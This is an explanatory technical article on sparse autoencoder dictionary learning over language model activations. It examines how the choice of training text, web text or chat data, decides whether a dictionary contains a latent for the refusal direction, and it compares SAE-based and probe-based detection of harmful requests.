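# Task-specific and semi-supervised dictionary learning on language model activations

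## How a sparse dictionary is trained, and where people can steer it

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for breaking up the internal states of a neural network into parts that people can read. In a language model, these states are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text. The method rewrites each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, in the hope that each pattern stands for one concept, such as a city, a grammatical form or a kind of request. Researchers usually let the patterns emerge from large amounts of unlabelled text. In task-specific dictionary learning, they choose the text or alter the training to suit one subject or behaviour. In semi-supervised dictionary learning, they also supply labels for some of the concepts they want the dictionary to contain.

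### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of *n* numbers for each token, called an activation. Each activation is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and we can ask whether particular directions in that space mean anything.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, builds on two hypotheses about how networks represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space, so an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks use almost perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than the space has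 dimensions.

The second claim requires some directions to overlap, because an *n*-dimensional space holds at most *n* directions that are all perpendicular to one another. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one direction also picks up whatever else is present and overlaps with it. This interference is tolerable because most concepts are absent from most tokens. For example, suppose two concepts share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. When only one of them is present, the sign of the number shows which. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each concept unexplained, while a readout that first sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of it as the concepts become rarer.

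So individual neurons, the separate numbers in the vector, are a poor place to look for concepts, and a method that returns at most *n* directions will miss some of them. Before its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic studied a small model in *Towards monosemanticity* and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns.

### The sparse autoencoder

A dictionary is a set of directions in activation space, learned so that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. Most researchers learn it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each of $M$ units, the latents:

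$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

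Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one latent, and $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))\,\right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly from meaningless latents. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over all tokens in the training text.

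Designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Templeton and colleagues set negative values to zero and penalised the sum of the strengths. This penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active, which is one reason later designs control the number of active latents instead. The JumpReLU design, which O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) use on medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, gives each latent a learned threshold and passes values above it through unchanged. TopK designs keep only the *K* strongest latents.

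### Three scores and their blind spots

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{x})}$$

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

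Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Write $CE$ for the model's average error in predicting the next token. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE(\text{reconstruction}) - CE(\text{original})}{CE(\text{zeros}) - CE(\text{original})}$$

In an invented example, if the error is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with reconstructions and 10.0 with zeros in place of the activations, the dictionary recovers 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%. This score makes dictionaries look better than they are, because replacing activations with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. O'Neill and colleagues cite a measurement by Gao and colleagues in which inserting a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 raised the error to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Some researchers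 replace the activation with its average instead of zeros, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

None of the three scores measures whether the latents match the concepts the model uses. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of the same size on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

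### How latents go wrong: splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one concept splits into several narrower latents. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Splitting can be harmless, but it can also leave no latent for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even though the model's behaviour may depend on that broader category. Splitting also doesn't prove that the model itself makes the finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues built data from exactly two clusters and found that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a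 lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific latent fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B that fired on tokens starting with S, but not on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired there instead, and its direction included the "starts with S" direction. Training favors this because one combined latent reconstructs the activation exactly as well as separate latents for the letter and the word, but incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested. The gaps look arbitrary. In an illustration from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, the latent for S fires on 95% of the right tokens and misses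 an unpredictable 5%. Someone who relies on such a latent to flag deception, for example, can't tell in advance which cases it will miss.

### Working from labels: probes, mean differences, steering

People who already know which concept they want to find can use simpler tools. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled concept, such as whether a token starts with S. Chanin and colleagues used such probes for comparison, and no dictionary latent matched them on average. An even simpler tool is a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it, such as French sentences minus English ones. It captures only differences that show up in the averages, and if only the French examples are about cooking, the direction will include cooking too.

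A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Steering is an intervention that changes a model's output by adding or removing a direction in its activations. Anthropic did this with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into its answers whatever users asked.

### Why rare concepts go without a latent

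An SAE has a fixed number of latents and far more candidate patterns than that. Which ones get a place follows, to a first approximation, from the average in the loss. Suppose that a dictionary gains one latent and everything else stays the same. On tokens where the latent is silent, the loss does not change. On tokens where it fires, the squared error falls by some amount. Averaged over the whole text, then, the latent is worth

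$$\text{worth} \approx \text{firing rate} \times \text{squared error saved per firing}$$

with the saving counted net of the sparsity penalty. This is an approximation. The saving from one latent depends on which others exist, and training moves all of them at once in small steps instead of ranking candidates. It does predict a bias, though, and an invented example shows how strong that bias can be.

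Concepts connected with refusal, the behaviour in which a chat model declines a request, almost never come up in web text. The last free latent could represent one of these concepts or a split of some common pattern, which adds very little each time but does so often.

| Candidate (invented numbers) | Fires on | Saves per firing | Worth per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal concept, web text | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 40 | 0.00004 |
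| Split of a common pattern | 1 token in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Refusal concept, chat data | 1 token in 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 |

On web text, the split is worth 25 times as much as the refusal concept and gets the latent, although the refusal concept saves 40 times as much each time it appears. In chat data, the refusal concept is worth 40 times as much as the split. The two are worth the same when the refusal concept appears in one token in 40,000. If web text contributed almost no refusal tokens, a mixture with one part chat in forty would reach that frequency, so the researchers in this example would not have to abandon web text.

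Templeton and colleagues found the same bias in a real dictionary. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but in the 34-million-latent dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their search looked at only the five strongest latents on each name, so it may have missed a few. A dictionary can also represent a place without a dedicated latent, by combining several broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

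They then measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. For all three sizes, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fire at all). The dictionary with 34 million latents had about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. It would also need more training text, since each concept presumably has to appear some minimum number of times.

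This measurement does not separate a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text from its frequency in the model's. The two texts closely resembled each other, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and the model may represent rare concepts more faintly. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues avoids this problem because it involves no language model. When they made some of the known directions occur far more often than others, the same two designs recovered 7 to 9% of the known directions, almost all from the most frequent. That points to the dictionary's own text as at least one cause, and researchers have tested this on refusal by changing that text while leaving the chat model unchanged.

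### Where people can intervene

The most direct way to change what a dictionary learns is to choose its training text, which changes the firing rates. A general dictionary is trained on unlabelled broad web or pretraining text, and a domain dictionary wholly or mainly on one kind of text, such as medical questions or chat logs. O'Neill and colleagues argue for domain dictionaries because broad text forces a fixed number of latents onto frequent, generic patterns. The drawback is that a concept that never occurs in the chosen text gets no latent, since a latent for it would not reduce the training loss.

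Researchers can also change the starting point and the objective. They can start from a finished general dictionary instead of random weights, so that training only has to add what the old one lacks. The objective affects what the latents are used for. Braun and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, trained one dictionary to reconstruct activations and another mainly to preserve the model's output. The first used 593 latents around a single high-variance direction, while the second used two. Perturbing that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output, so most of the 593 latents represented variation that mattered little to it.

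Labels are the third place where people can steer the dictionary. Training ties a labelled latent to a concept that people named in advance, and the latent stays tied to that concept however rare it is. A dictionary can reserve some latents for labelled concepts and train the rest, the free latents, without labels, or it can consist of labelled directions alone. But somebody has to know that the concept exists and collect examples of it, and any incidental pattern in those examples ends up in the direction.

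### Between discovery and hypothesis testing

These choices fall between two styles of research. In open-ended discovery, researchers train a dictionary and then look through it to see what the model represents. In hypothesis testing, they name a concept first, then check whether the model represents it and what it does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the two by whether concepts are the input of a task or its output, and use this distinction to explain why SAEs have done badly in some studies and well in others.

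Kantamneni and colleagues tested the detection of known concepts on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read SAE latents did no better than classifiers that read the activations directly. This is expected, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it came from. Wu and colleagues found that prompting or fine-tuning a model steered it better than SAE latents did.

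As an example of discovering unknown concepts, Movva and colleagues used an SAE to find which properties of news headlines predict how many people engage with them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for "rabbit" that was active before the model began the second line of a couplet ending in that word, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check the claim without the latent, but when a latent is used as a detector, the cases it misses directly reduce the detector's performance.

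The evidence for this division is less clear-cut than the division itself, with only a handful of studies on each side. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, and that on an opposing view the most important problems, including steering, involve known concepts anyway. A dictionary trained on chat logs, or one with some labelled latents, doesn't fit entirely into either style, because its makers specify roughly what it should find and leave the rest to be learned in training.

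A dictionary's relevance is the degree to which it represents the domain, behaviour or concepts that people chose in advance. One can measure this by whether a latent exists for a chosen concept, how accurately that latent fires, or how much variance the dictionary explains on text from the domain. An unexpected finding is a latent or structure that the choice of corpus, behaviour or labels did not already name and that held up under testing, though the concept itself may be familiar. In a dictionary trained on medical questions, for example, a latent for a particular disease is relevant but expected. A latent that tracked whether the examiner was trying to trick the candidate (an invented case) would be unexpected if it held up under testing.

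A plausible description is not enough to count a latent as a finding, because people find meaning easily. Shi and colleagues recount a study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated either a coordinate of the language model BERT or a random direction. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for real coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Automated descriptions have a similar weakness. On a measure of how well a description predicts a latent's firing, dictionaries with some weights frozen at random values scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Better evidence is that the description holds on new text of a different kind, or that changing the latent changes the model's output as the description predicts.

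## Refusal in a small chat model: web text against chat data

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it on conversations to produce a chat model that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. To train a dictionary for the chat model, researchers must choose which of the two models to collect activations from and what text to run through it.

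*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda, 2024) compares dictionaries trained on base models with dictionaries trained on chat models. For each of three pairs of models, the researchers trained one dictionary on each model, using text from the Pile, which stands in for web text here, and then swapped the dictionaries. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary raised the error in predicting the next token from 1.70 to 1.80, while the chat model's own dictionary raised it to 1.78. Transfer looked worse by variance explained, which was 61% for the base model's dictionary and 69% for the chat model's own. For the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, the figures were 59% and 76%.

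The swap failed for the third pair, Gemma v1 2B, where the borrowed dictionary's squared error was about sixteen times the variance it was supposed to explain. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models. All these figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activation norms, such as the beginning-of-text marker, which the borrowed dictionaries could not reconstruct. A separate replication, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, likewise concluded that whether a dictionary transfers depends on the model and on how its developers fine-tuned it.

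One result pointed to the second choice. Both Mistral dictionaries did worse on the chat model's own replies to instructions than on the Pile. Even the native one explained 54% of the variance on the replies, compared with 69% on the Pile.

### One model, two kinds of text

In a follow-up the same year, the four researchers trained two SAEs on the same model but different text. Both used activations from the middle of the 24 layers of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, had 32,768 latents, and were trained on 400 million tokens. The general dictionary was trained on the Pile, and the domain dictionary on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and various chat models. All other training settings were the same.

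They also wrapped every Pile passage in Qwen's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so that both dictionaries were trained on text with the markers that open and close a turn. Otherwise, the web-text dictionary might have failed on chat data just because its training text lacked those markers.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Added prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
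| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

Each dictionary explains about six percentage points more of the variance on its own kind of text than the other does, with fewer active latents. On chat text, the web-text dictionary adds about 29% more prediction error than the chat-data dictionary, while on web text the chat-data dictionary adds more than twice as much as the web-text dictionary. Specialising in one kind of text therefore meant doing worse on the other, although the researchers computed each figure on only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

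To find out which concepts a dictionary is missing, the researchers needed a concept whose direction they already knew, because a six-point difference in explained variance doesn't identify the missing concepts.

### Refusal as a known target

Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. The Qwen researchers computed this difference-in-means direction, $\mathbf{r}$, from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token before the reply.

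They then passed the same activations through each dictionary and took the difference between the average reconstructions. Each reconstruction is an offset plus a weighted sum of latent directions. The offset is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmful}})] - \mathbb{E}[f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmless}})]$$

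The number $\mu_i$ is how much more strongly latent *i* fires, on average, on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. A negative value means the latent fires more strongly, on average, on harmless instructions.

The researchers compared $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ with $\mathbf{r}$ using cosine similarity and relative error. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, but it ignores length. Relative error, $\|\mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\| / \|\mathbf{r}\|$, also penalises a reconstruction that points the right way but is too short. The chat-data dictionary was clearly better on both. A third dictionary, trained only on the users' instructions from LmSys without the replies, also beat the web-text one on cosine similarity, even though it was trained on only 100 million tokens.

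A dictionary could still pass this test by spreading refusal over hundreds of latents, which would make it hard for a person to interpret. So the researchers ranked the latents by the size of $\mu_i$, kept the top *k*, and fitted new weights to bring their sum as close to $\mathbf{r}$ as possible. The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat-data dictionary. Because ranking by $\mu_i$ might have missed a well-aligned latent, the researchers also searched each whole dictionary for the one latent closest to $\mathbf{r}$. The chat-data dictionary again had a much closer match.

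### What the latents fire on

The researchers then looked at the chat passages on which the top three latents of each dictionary fired most strongly.

| Dictionary | $\mu_i$ | What the latent fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat data | 1.55 | Turn markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat data | 0.92 | The same, often where the request involves sexual content |
| Chat data | −0.79 | Turn markers at the end of a harmless instruction |
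| Web text | 1.18 | Turn markers, but often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks and some turn markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | Turn markers at the end of a harmless instruction |

Two of the chat-data latents push towards refusal and one pushes away from it. The web-text dictionary found only the harmless side of this contrast, presumably because its training text consisted of ordinary passages formatted as instructions. Its other two latents have no obvious connection with refusal. The researchers describe these interpretations as shallow and possibly wrong. They also drew the example passages from chat text, so they interpreted the web-text latents on a different kind of text from the one used in training.

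The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction was a different one. It seems to fire on mentions of harm in general, including words like "bomb" and "terrorists", and not mainly at the end of a request. This is roughly what one would expect if firing rates decide which concepts get a latent, since web text mentions bombs far more often than it contains requests for an assistant's help with one. The dictionary had a latent for harm as a subject but apparently none for a harmful request that the model is about to refuse. The closest chat-data latent was also more effective for steering than the closest web-text latent.

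### Why the data mattered more than the model

Both dictionaries so far were trained on activations from the chat model. To compare the two choices directly, the researchers trained two more on activations from the base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same tokens and chat formatting. They then tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction.

| Activations from | Training text | L0 | Variance explained, on the dictionary's own kind of text |
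|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chat model | Web | 63 | 80.8% |
| Base model | Chat | 54 | 80.1% |
| Base model | Web | 56 | 79.3% |

The four dictionaries score almost the same on these standard measures but differ on refusal. The dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and it had a single latent closer to that direction. For refusal, using chat data therefore mattered more than using the chat model.

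This result is surprising because the base model hasn't had the fine-tuning that is supposed to teach refusal. It means that the base model's activations on conversations already vary along something close to the direction the chat model uses to refuse. A dictionary can learn that direction if its training text contains enough harmful requests. LmSys conversations also include chat models' replies, some of which are refusals, so the base model's input contained refusals even if the model would seldom have produced them.

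### How far the result goes

The experiment used one very small model, one SAE design and one dictionary per dataset. Having only one dictionary per dataset may matter most for the "one against 32" comparison, because two training runs on identical data can give rather different latents. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared two dictionaries of 12,288 latents for the small model GPT-2. They differed only in their random starting weights, and about 55% of their latents had matching directions. A second run on chat data could conceivably have split refusal over two or three latents.

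The same study makes it less likely that the gap between web text and chat data was a chance effect of the starting weights. Changing the training text while keeping the starting weights reduced the share of matching latents to between 6% and 29%. The lowest figure came from comparing a collection of synthetic stories with broad web text, and the highest from comparing two broad text collections. These shares are probably all too high because the matching method could pair several latents with the same partner, but changing the text still had a larger effect than changing any other setting in the study. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good reconstruction of activations doesn't guarantee that a second run will yield the same latents. The nearly equal scores of the four Qwen dictionaries are thus weak evidence that they contain similar latents.

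The other limit is that the target was a refusal direction the researchers knew before they trained anything, since 64 labelled pairs are enough to compute it. Their test therefore measures relevance, and does not reward a dictionary for revealing anything about refusal that the averaged direction leaves out, though there may well be more to find. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal is more than a single direction, and uses dictionaries to separate the latents shared by different categories of refusal from those specific to one. The second chat-data latent in the Qwen experiment, which responds most to sexual content, looks like one of the specific kind. A score for matching one average direction cannot distinguish a dictionary that separates such categories well from one that merely spreads refusal across several latents.

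### Does fine-tuning create new concepts?

Two years later, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) seemed to point the other way. It argues that a dictionary trained on a base model and web text still fits the chat model, because fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active and adds few new ones. The paper calls this change feature drift. If this is right, there may be little reason to train on chat data.

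Galichin and colleagues studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. Each base-model dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. They then changed the test conditions one at a time. Running chat text instead of web text through the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, still on chat text, added another 2 to 3%. Dictionaries trained from the start on the chat model and chat text were about 9% better than the base-model dictionaries, although they had only a quarter as many training tokens.

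These numbers agree with the Qwen experiment on its main point. Changing the text did about twice as much damage as changing the model. The emphasis differs, since Galichin and colleagues consider a loss of 7 to 9% small.

Their evidence for drift comes from feeding identical web text to both models of a pair and keeping only the tokens on which the two activations clearly diverge, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. At the three depths, that was 13 to 17% of tokens. They computed two ratios on them. The first divides the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations:

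$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, and the measured values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The second ratio is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two models mostly activated different latents on these tokens.

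This fits the drift account but does not establish it. The selected tokens are the ones on which the base and chat activations are far apart, so that distance is easy to beat. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones, so a good reconstruction would look like recombined concepts even if the model had acquired a new one. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries reconstructed well while missing directions. Crosscoders, dictionaries that a base model and its fine-tuned version share, were built to distinguish recombined concepts from new ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses them to track which concepts shift and which emerge. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier crosscoder results that found concepts specific to the fine-tuned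 model, such as tool use and apologies.

The refusal part of *Feature Drift* is the best place to see whether the two sets of results conflict. Galichin and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they picked the *k* latents from the web-text dictionary whose firing differed most between the two kinds of instruction, then looked for the combination of those latents' directions that best matched the chat model's refusal direction.

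| Latents used | Cosine similarity, latents picked in the base model | Cosine similarity, latents picked in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both selections. In steering tests, the direction built from the chat model's selection had a strong effect on refusal, and the one built from the base model's selection had a much weaker effect, so the drifted latents seem to matter for behaviour.

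But the results in the right-hand column are also what we would expect, given the Qwen experiment, from a dictionary trained on web text. A combination of 64 latents has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. The best single latent reaches only 0.10. The Qwen project began when Krzyzanowski found that the refusal direction in this same model, Gemma-2-2B, was spread over many latents of a published web-text dictionary. Galichin and colleagues used a dictionary twice as wide as the ones for Qwen, but it still had no single latent for refusal. Part of the shortfall may come from their method, which allows only positive weights. The Qwen researchers could use a latent that fires on harmless instructions, and this method cannot.

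I don't see a contradiction between the measurements. A web-text dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations nearly as well as before on average and still have no good latent for refusal, because requests that provoke refusal contribute little to the average. The two papers use "existing concept" differently. In *Feature Drift*, a concept exists if it has a latent in the base model's dictionary, and refusal is a new mixture of such latents. In the Qwen experiment, refusal is close to a single direction that the base model already has and that the web-text dictionary missed. On the second reading, refusal looks like a mixture only because the dictionary was trained on the wrong text. Training a base-model dictionary for Gemma on chat data would test this. If one latent then matched the refusal direction, the mixture would be a property of the dictionary and not of the model.

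Galichin and colleagues count the Qwen result as support for their view, which is fair, since it also implies that fine-tuning reused something already in the base model. But their data also give a reason for caution. The borrowed dictionaries lost very little on the Qwen2.5 models, and Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the pretraining text of Qwen's base models. If the older Qwen 1.5 was also pretrained on a lot of conversation, its base model had already learned a good deal about assistants and refusals, and a refusal direction was easier to find there than it would be in other model families.

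### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, address the dependence on data differently, by training the dictionary on text the model generates itself. They worry that any outside text, even text close to the intended use, contains material the model never learned to handle. A dictionary might then learn latents for quirks of the text that do not reflect anything the model represents. They give the model only the marker that opens a text, let it generate freely, and collect about 100 million tokens this way for most models.

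To measure stability, they trained each dictionary twice from different starting weights, matched latents one to one between the two runs, and counted the share of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They compared self-generated text with three instruction datasets, using the base models Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, whose public training text excludes such datasets by design.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
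|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.715 | 0.291 |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.714 | 0.223 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.713 | 0.221 |
| FLAN | 0.611 | 0.128 |

Self-generated text has a real stability advantage in the larger model but practically none in the smaller one, except against FLAN. Text from the other Pythia model also gave less stable dictionaries than the model's own text, although both models had learned from the same data. When compared with ordinary web text, across five other models and two web collections, self-generated text gave the less stable dictionary in nine of ten comparisons. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know, and that their own sample was too narrow because it began with only a small fraction of the possible first tokens.

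Cho and colleagues' dictionaries did better than the web-trained ones on other measures. In five of seven models, they had fewer fake latents, defined as latents that fire on more than a tenth of randomly generated token sequences. The exceptions were the Pythia models, which had been trained only on the Pile. Classifiers using the output of Cho and colleagues' dictionaries were also more accurate than those using the web-trained ones in 12 of 18 cases.

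This is compatible with the Qwen result because the two studies measured different things. Cho and colleagues treat instructions as bad training text for a base model, while the Qwen researchers got their refusal latent by using instructions with a base model. But stability is a property of the whole dictionary, and a dictionary can be less repeatable overall while containing a much better latent for one concept. Self-generated text also does not help with rare concepts. A base model writing freely will produce harmful requests about as rarely as they occur in its pretraining text, so the dictionary would again struggle to learn a refusal latent. The outcome might be different for a chat model, but Cho and colleagues did not test any.

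### What people train on now

Google DeepMind combined several of these ideas in its dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The team started each chat-model dictionary from the finished base-model one and fine-tuned it on conversations. The users' prompts come from LmSys and another public collection, and the replies come from the Gemma model under study. The Qwen researchers had suggested using the studied model's own replies as an improvement on LmSys, whose replies come from many different models. Starting from the base dictionary also reduces the training data needed. In their earlier work on transfer, Kissane and colleagues brought Mistral's base dictionary close to the quality of a native chat one with 5 million tokens, whereas training from scratch took 800 million.

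How researchers feed conversations to the model may matter as much as which ones they choose. Dictionary training usually strings documents together and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so the model reads the start of one conversation with the end of an unrelated one still in view. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, argue that this adds noise to each training step. If the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the useful part of the update, its variance simply adds to the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio:

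$$\text{signal-to-noise} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}]\|^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, the direction in which one training step changes the dictionary's weights. They measured a ratio of 0.50 when they processed each conversation separately and 0.26 with blocks. They also compared three dictionaries for the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, one trained on blocks of the Pile, one on blocks of chat data, and one on separate conversations. In the last, 21.1% of latents met their standard for high quality, against 7.0% and 10.2% in the two trained on blocks. Switching from the Pile to chat data changed the figure by about three points, whichever of the two scored higher, and separating the conversations raised it about eleven points above the better one. They used only 41 million tokens per dictionary, a tenth of what the Qwen researchers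 used, so these differences could change with longer training.

Other researchers have continued to use web text. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses dictionaries trained on OpenWebText for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) departs further from the intended use by applying a dictionary for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, trained on general text, to the instruction-tuned version. The refusal direction decomposes into latents for ways of speaking, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of these latents produces the opening token that carries the causal effect. The study contrasts refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so its refusal direction may differ from the one in the earlier experiments.

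It also reports that the dictionary has no latent that marks confabulation (made-up answers). The Qwen experiment makes that absence hard to interpret. The model may have no such signal, or it may have one that general text seldom activates. In the second case, a dictionary trained on the model's own wrong answers could still find it.

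## Detecting harmful requests: do better-chosen training data beat a simple classifier?

In the Qwen experiment, training the dictionary on chat data produced a latent much closer to the refusal direction. Latents like that might help detect harmful requests, which developers can already do with little compute by training a linear probe on labelled prompts. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared such probes with classifiers built on dictionaries trained on text chosen for the task.

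Both teams used AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold above which a developer would treat a prompt as harmful, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold the developer picks.

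### Adding text about one topic

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for latents specific to biological weapons in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had few. The closest matches responded to dangerous or illegal items in general. The researchers then oversampled the topic by mixing extra synthetic text about it into the dictionary's training data. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted a harmful prompt was specific to the topic.

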